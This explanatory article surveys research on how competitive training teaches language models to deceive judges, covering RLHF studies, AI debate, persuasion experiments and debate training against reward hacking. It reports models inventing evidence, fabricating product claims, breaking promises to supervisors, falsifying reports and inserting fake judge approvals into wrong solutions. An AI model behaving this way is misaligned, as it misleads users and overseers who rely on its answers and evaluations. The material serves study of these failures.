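# Preventing deception of human evaluators when AI models are trained against each other

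## How competing for a judge's approval can teach a model to deceive

In the later stages of training a language model, a judge scores the model's answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics or programming, the judge can be a program that compares the answer with a key. Most of what people want from these models, such as a summary of a long report or a plan for an experiment, has no key, so a person or another model has to judge the answer. Several training methods try to improve on that judgment by making models compete. One model argues for an answer, another attacks it, and the judge decides which wins. Rewarding the opponent for exposing lies makes lying riskier, but the contest also gives both models practice at persuading the judge, whether or not they are right.

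### Rewarding what the judge believes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of a model's answers. Human ratings cost too much to collect for every training step, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to raise its score from the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model rates or compares the answers instead of people.

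The truth of an answer affects training only through somebody's judgement of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, how a human evaluator with limited time rates it, and the automatic score that training uses as a proxy for that rating. While the three agree, training that raises the score also makes answers more correct. When they diverge, training still raises the score, whether or not the answers become more correct. If evaluators tend to trust confident prose full of figures, a reward model fitted to their ratings will score such prose highly, and the model being trained will learn to write it. Random errors by the judge do less harm than systematic ones like this, because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

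Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits errors in the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges wrongly reward. In the paper's training run without an opponent, the reward rose while the answers got worse. Deception here means output that leads the judge to a false belief and that training reinforces for that reason. This definition does not require intent, since a model can learn a misleading habit simply because the habit scored well.

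### The 2018 debate proposal

A person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based a training method on that difference. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to raise its own chance of winning. Training a model against copies of itself is known as self-play. After training, users need only the opening answer, without a debate.

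OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one side can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not everything relevant to the choice, but two opponents chose that line and each had reason to make its strongest move.

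Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, an algorithm limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation takes the place of the human. When it checks one model's answers, it can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to verify. When it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger.

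For example, a judge who can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime can check a count of the primes below an enormous number, even though the judge could never do the count alone. One player states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The players keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. This result assumes that both players play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake in the final test.

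Whether debate rewards honesty when the judges are human depends on an empirical claim, which Irving and colleagues put as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game (a set of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only its own), and that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium.

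The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, trained beforehand and then held fixed, that saw only six pixels of each image. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, while the honest player won 88.9% of the games when the players chose them. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. The successful lies were concentrated in certain pairs of digits. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

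The test was very different from people arguing in words. A search program chose the moves, so no debater was trained, and neither player could misreport a pixel's value. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

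### When honesty pays

Recent experiments often use an asymmetric version of the game, in which a proposer offers an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. In the 2018 game, neither debater has to lie, since both may defend the same true answer. But under the newer rules, a critic facing a true answer is rewarded only to the extent that the judge makes a mistake.

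Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, writes the idealised game in a compact form. Let *J(a,c)* be the chance that the judge accepts answer *a* after reading critique *c*. The critic looks for the critique that makes *J* smallest. A proposer who expects this looks for the answer with the highest *J* under its worst critique:

max over *a* of [ min over *c* of *J(a,c)* ]

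Training therefore rewards honesty only if the proposer's best true answer holds up better than its best false answer when each faces its most damaging critique. Every defence that relies on an opponent depends on this condition. The comparison must use the false answer that is hardest to refute, rather than an average one, because the proposer chooses its lie.

Some invented numbers show how easily the condition can fail. Suppose the proposer can give either a true answer or a polished false one.

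| | Judge accepts the true answer | Judge accepts the false answer | Answer that pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 80% | False |
| Honest critic | 60% | 30% | True |
| Misleading critic | 25% | 30% | False |

The top row is consultancy, the usual comparison condition in debate experiments, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. There, the polished false answer scores ten points higher than the true one, so training will favour the false answer. An honest critic finds the error in the false answer and lowers its score by fifty points. The same critic can find only a minor flaw in the true answer, such as a skipped step, and lowers its score by ten. A misleading critic invents a serious flaw in the true answer and the judge believes it, which puts the false answer ahead again by five points. The false answer stays at 30% because the honest objection was already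 the most effective one against it.

Against the true answer, the critic wins 40% of the time with an honest critique and 75% of the time with a misleading one. A critic trained to win will therefore move from honest critiques (second row) to misleading ones (third row) unless it is penalised for misleading, the proposer can reply, or the judge recognises that the critique is misleading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in tests on code and logic with model judges, a critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. Those tests did not examine training.

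The formula is based on the optimistic assumption that both players find their best move. In practice, if a refutation exists but the critic cannot find it, training rewards the lie.

### Evidence from people and from a production model

The clearest evidence about human evaluators comes from consultancy. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models, of about seven billion parameters each, with ordinary RLHF and asked people to check their answers before and after training. In the reading comprehension task, people saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. This task used two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the programming task,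 the model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

The final evaluators were 35 readers recruited online, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more when they were right. Their judgments were checked against the known correct answers.

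| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. A control suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the answers improved and the model's mistakes fooled people far less often.

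The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on running tests. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The model's earlier attempt had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and usually failed the evaluator's first test. This result is a little less surprising because the programming reward was designed to imitate the evaluators' habits. The result from the run on general preferences is harder to dismiss because that run used a widely accepted source of feedback. All of these results are from 2024, with models far weaker than today's and evaluators who had little time and no critic to help them.

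A model that has learned the intended task and one that has learned to please its judge behave identically as long as the judge rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers saying that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second version was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both versions then attempted a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

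The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early copy broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late copy's reasoning includes "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and it then breaks the promise. The late copy's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9%, when it usually kept its promise because it had learned that doing so scored well. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

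Højmark and colleagues call this disposition reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking, since a model can learn one narrow cheat without learning to follow its grader's preferences in general. The two do seem to occur together. In a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. With similar training, Kimi K2.5's shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

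The o3 trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the model in other ways. The grader was also automated, and the model had no rival to argue against. The finding still matters for competitive training because a reward-seeking proposer will be honest only where it expects the judge to reward honesty. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct when the grader is imperfect.

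### Answers, verdicts and honesty

Experiments on competitive training report three measures that are easy to confuse. Answer accuracy is how often the proposer is right. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the ground truth. Honesty is whether a speaker's statements are true and not misleading, and it has to be checked separately for the proposer and the critic.

If the misleading critic in the invented example cut acceptance of the true answer to 35% instead of 25%, the true answer would beat the false one by five points, and training would push the proposer towards the truth. Even if the proposer ended up telling the truth every time, the critic would still argue dishonestly in every debate. The judge would reject 65% of the true answers and so be right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. As Arcadia Alignment observes, the proposer's accuracy can rise without the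 judge's rising, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

Conversely, if developers add an honest critic after the proposer has finished training, the judge will catch more errors, but the proposer will still make just as many.

Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who takes the model's answer without seeing a debate needs the answer to be right, while a reviewer who relies on the verdict needs an accurate judge. The critic's honesty can matter in both cases, because Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles, and a model that learns to bluff as a critic might also bluff in other work.

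## Instructing competing models to stay truthful

The easiest defence is to tell the models not to mislead anyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users, with instructions in every prompt to stick to the facts. But in most runs the models became both more persuasive and more misleading.

### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

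In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. Each prompt set a competitive goal and required accuracy. For example, the pitch had to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description", and the post had to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

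The judge was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini model, playing 20 characters in turn. The example characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages that the same model had written about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose a message. The message with more votes won. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check them against the product description.

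El and Zou trained two open-weight models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two messages, so it can learn which parts of a pitch appealed to them.

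A second model, gpt-4o, checked each test message for misconduct by answering a yes-or-no question. For sales, the question was whether the pitch recommended or justified conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic absent from the source text. That definition misses lies that contain no numbers, and it counts true figures that the tested model took from elsewhere.

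### What the headline percentages mean

El and Zou's abstract reports a gain in each task alongside a rise in misconduct. The gains are absolute. Trained and untrained models wrote competing messages in the tests, and "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons, compared with 50% for an even match. The rises in misconduct are relative and start from low base rates.

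| Task | Gain in win rate | Rise in flagged messages | Share flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | +14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | +4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | +22.3% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | +7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | +188.6% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% → 4.79% |

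Only the two social media figures come from the same run. In sales, the run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deceptive pitches, and the run that gained 5.9 points had a 14.0% rise. In elections, the run that gained 4.9 points had a 26.2% rise in disinformation.

The sales result is also weak because the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, and gpt-4o's count varied between passes over the same pitches. It flagged 2.54% of pitches in two of three passes both before and after training. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer. All three passes flagged 1.5% to 1.8% of posts before training (roughly 17 posts) and 4.6% to 4.9% after (roughly 49). One post written after training raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from the article's "at least 78" to 80.

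On social media, by contrast, Llama's flagged posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, although it won more often. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Some results changed, so the falsehoods that help a model win evidently depend on the judge. Deceptive sales pitches again became more common, by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four runs.

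El and Zou checked the detector by hand on 20 messages per question, half of them flagged. They agreed with it on 18 of the 20 for misrepresentation and for each kind of disinformation. Ten unflagged messages are too few to show how much deception the detector misses. If only 3% of the unflagged pitches were deceptive, it would have missed more deceptive pitches than it caught.

The size of the instruction's effect is also unknown, because El and Zou report no run without it. They also report no run that trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have separated the effect of the judge's preferences from that of fine-tuning itself. Still, in at least one case, the instruction failed to prevent a large rise.

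### Why reward overrides the instruction

An instruction to stay truthful affects what a model writes at the start of training. The reward determines which of those messages the model learns from, and a judge who has never seen the instruction does not penalise a message for breaking it.

A simple calculation shows the consequence. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*. If the model writes two pitches per product, the share of winners with an invented detail is

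*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

With *p* at 2% and *w* at 60%, the share among the winners is 2.4%. A model that learned to reproduce the winners exactly would invent details a fifth more often after one round, and in more than 11% of its pitches after ten rounds. A better instruction that halved the starting share to 1% would delay this growth by about four rounds. The growth stops only if invented details no longer help a pitch win, which means bringing *w* down to 50% or less.

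Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested stronger wording over longer training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in real cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, a larger model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) that estimated the probability of the defendant's guilt after each turn. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, and there was no defence counsel.

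The basic prompt already told the models to "Be honest about what you present." Against a sceptical juror whose belief started at 10%, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average gain in belief from 49 points to 86 for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, one prosecutor made up surveillance video from a pub.

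Wei and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt that defined 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones, and explicitly prohibited inventing evidence. Before reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the forbidden tactics per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning the models first on 614 clean transcripts reduced forbidden tactics by 16% to 45%. Both effects faded once training rewarded only the juror's belief, although models fine-tuned on transcripts from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer forbidden tactics. In one transcript, the prosecutor's reasoning includes "No false claims or misrepresentation", but the prosecutor then cites a letter that is not in the evidence.

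Later versions of the models were worse at recognising which claims they had invented, especially when Wei and colleagues asked in the middle of a trial. This might explain why the prosecutors broke the rule, but when extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting inventions, they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Larger models and actual debate training show similar behaviour. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested usually followed its grader rather than OpenAI's leadership. Kenton and colleagues found that reward overrode their "Honest Broker" prompt.

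### Putting honesty into the reward

The remedy that worked best for Wei and colleagues was a penalty. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was

rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of forbidden tactic used

A forbidden tactic that the auditor catches now benefits a model only if it raises the juror's final probability by more than 30 points. With the longer prompt and 200 training steps, forbidden tactics per trial fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts increased the reductions to 72% and 61%.

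The penalised prosecutors were less persuasive. Without the clean transcripts, training improved their effect on the juror by only about a quarter, compared with 76% and 132% in the runs with the basic prompt and no penalty. Most of the reduction in misconduct came from less use of coercive tactics, such as dictating what the juror should believe. Distortion, which includes inventing evidence, was harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty applies only once per trial to each kind of tactic, so a prosecutor that has invented one exhibit gets no further penalty for inventing five more.

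The penalty also requires an auditor with access to the truth. Here the auditor was another copy of the juror's model that had the full evidence list, and in a sample of 30 trials it agreed with human reviewers on 95% of its verdicts. A human evaluator whose task is too long or too specialised to check is in the same position as the juror, who did not have the list.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), avoids that requirement by using complaints. In a simulated marketplace, a merchant's rating falls when complaints exceed the level that honest sellers attract by accident. The lower rating alone barely changed what the model merchants wrote. When the merchants also kept in memory a short note reminding them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their rating and sales, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage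 points in two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 in two closed ones. The scheme depends on buyers discovering that a seller misled them, so it offers little protection against lies that nobody notices.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for honesty lowered the deception rate by 11 percentage points, to 40%, and was the only training remedy with a clear effect. Training for business success did not clearly raise the rate, so the pattern El and Zou found does not appear in every setting.

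### Instructions without training

Some models disregard honesty instructions even when they haven't been trained to win. Yang and colleagues tried six versions of an honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When prompted to win at all costs, models playing merchants invented 43% to 93% of the features they added with these instructions, compared with 82% to 99% without them. Only a warning about the reputation penalty helped much, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which still invented 48% and 43%.

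Results for newer models are more favourable. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), five production models wrote descriptions of real data-collection tools, and buyer models then chose between them. The sellers' prompt told them to get chosen more often and did not mention honesty. Final descriptions by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own sample output contradicted. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average reached 4.7 for the Amazon tools. In ten-round reruns, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild.

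In Tang and colleagues' market, the sellers saw which descriptions were winning, but their weights never changed, so the same model reread the instruction in every round. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so an instruction that works well in such a market can still gradually lose its effect during training.

Model size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 frontier models that ran rival vending businesses and were given no instructions about conduct. They classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, and better-performing models did not have lower rates. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues trained the models to win, so a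 frontier model under the kind of pressure that El and Zou applied could behave better or worse than the small ones.

### Competition without refutation

El and Zou's models competed but could not respond to each other. One of their trained models described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A rival could beat that pitch by sounding more attractive, but it couldn't point out that the silicone was made up. Because this setup resembles consultancy with two consultants, the result is evidence against relying on instructions but doesn't show that debate fails.

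Tang and colleagues connect this situation to the economic theory of cheap talk. If every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its product can do, and buyers cannot check, all sellers will make the claims that sell best, and buyers will learn nothing from them. Their market came close to this under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The descriptions grew so alike that buyers mostly took the first tool on the list, and their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, near the 28% expected from random choice.

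People may be easier or harder to fool than these model judges. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, almost exactly the rate among the simulated buyers. El and Zou did not ask whether anyone believed a false claim, and they suggest that real users might use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims. Wei and colleagues deliberately made their juror unusually credulous by stating in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

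Tang and colleagues propose that the marketplace publish a record of what each tool returns, so buyers can check the claims. In a debate, an opponent could provide the same check by quoting the product description, as long as the judge can verify the quotation and the opponent gains more from pointing out a real error than from inventing one.

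## Training a critic against the proposer

A critic rewarded when the judge rejects the proposer's answer has an incentive to point out invented details or broken steps that the judge would have missed. Debate was proposed in 2018, but good evidence that training such a critic helps came only years later. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. Their experiment, published in August 2026, used mathematics problems and a language model as the judge.

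### Earlier attempts to train debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue about long passages of text. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw a question, two possible answers and an argument for each, but not the passage. A program marked which quotations came from the passage. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had struggled to respond to an opponent.

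Training made the debaters more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when it heard stronger debaters. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers, its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. That gain is stronger evidence about the effect of training judges than about the effect of competition between debaters.

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, improved a judge's accuracy without training it on their debates. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned beforehand on people's verdicts in older debates. Each debater gave two speeches and could answer its opponent in the second. Rewarding the debaters for the judge's confidence in their side raised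 the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in the same way, with no opponent, did not raise it.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants appeared to quote less and repeated themselves more. But refutation seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit came from having evidence for both answers.

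In the experiments by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters could help the judge simply by quoting a text that it could not see. Someone checking a proof or a computer program can usually see all of it and still can't tell whether it is right. The researchers also assigned each debater an answer, so one debater always had to defend a false one, and they measured the judge's accuracy rather than whether the model gave better answers. Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer, showed the judge the whole solution, and measured whether the answers improved.

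### How the training works

One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the proposer and the critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. It is a frozen judge, meaning that it never changes during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and each has a single correct answer. A round of training goes as follows:

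1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic loses reward for exceeding it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
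4. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic gets the rest, 1 − *r*. Six votes out of eight for the answer earn them 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared model, using roughly half of each batch to improve it as a proposer and half to improve it as a critic.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. In one, the same judge read the solution with no critique, which is a form of consultancy. In the other, a program rewarded the proposer whenever its final answer matched the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve. The other two methods used the answer key only to measure the results.

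The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge during training. This setup imitates a likely practice at AI companies, where an existing model grades its successor during training.

In their plain-language account, Kenton and colleagues say they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case whatever the facts. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as its attacks push the proposer towards correct answers.

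### Detecting a fooled judge

A rising reward could mean that the proposer is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using a statistic called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It depends on four counts:

- true positives (TP), correct answers that the judge accepts
- true negatives (TN), wrong answers that it rejects
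- false positives (FP), wrong answers that it accepts
- false negatives (FN), correct answers that it rejects

The coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The invented figures below show why it is more informative than the judge's accuracy. In each row, the proposer gives 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones.

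| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 630 | 90 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Judge after hacking | 690 | 240 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Judge that accepts everything | 700 | 300 | 1.00 | 70% | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the proposer gets no better at mathematics, but its reward rises by 0.21. The judge's accuracy falls by only nine points because most answers are correct, so a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything. The MCC drops by almost half. It would also drop if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

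A falling MCC does not prove hacking, because a proposer that gets better at mathematics may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, which are harder for an honest judge to catch. The evidence for hacking is much stronger when the MCC and the proposer's accuracy both fall while the reward rises.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

All three happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer without a critic. Its accuracy rose at first, peaked early and then declined, while its reward kept climbing. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These are the results on held-out problems:

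| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Model judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy holds |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two points. Kenton and colleagues express this as a share of the distance between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key:

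(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If a second run with the answer key had peaked one point higher, the critic would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raises the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, but the attempts mostly succeed or fail together.

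They care more about what happens after the peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who had one would use it for the reward instead of a judge. Without one, the developer sees only the reward and has no reason to stop at the peak. Comparing peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, where a developer would probably train past the peak and release a worse model. Training past the peak does little harm when there is a critic.

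A developer who watches only the reward can be badly misled. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own verdicts as the reward and suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at 20%.

The stability DeepMind saw with a critic might be partly due to slower learning, which could delay hacking by itself. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter when they trained with a critic, because two-player training was otherwise unstable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Their three runs without a critic differ only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much of the delay is due to the critic.

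Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers and critics from different stages of a run against each other. Later proposers beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics beat earlier ones until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not seem to be cycling through strategies that beat one another. This offers some reassurance, because accuracy held for more than half of the run after the proposer had apparently done most of its learning, though it could still collapse in a longer run.

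### What the models learned to write

When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that approved of the answer and were written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems to be flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

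In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible pile gives 704. After its wrong answer, the proposer added imagined comments from the critic and the judge, including "Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

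Tricks like these also spread easily from one problem to another. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems and found that hacking set in faster. When the reward came from the answer key, the proposer did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit it uses everywhere.

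With a critic added, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge went back to checking solutions step by step. In a published example, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that the expression could reach a certain bound. The critic explained, in fewer than 100 words, that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one at that point. The judge checked the claim and correctly rejected the answer.

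The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. In another published example, the critic claimed that a correct solution contained a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase copied from its instructions. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

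Those instructions were meant to prevent such attacks. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the critic to put the truth first, confirm correct solutions, and regard misleading the judge as a failure. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never call it correct. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt.

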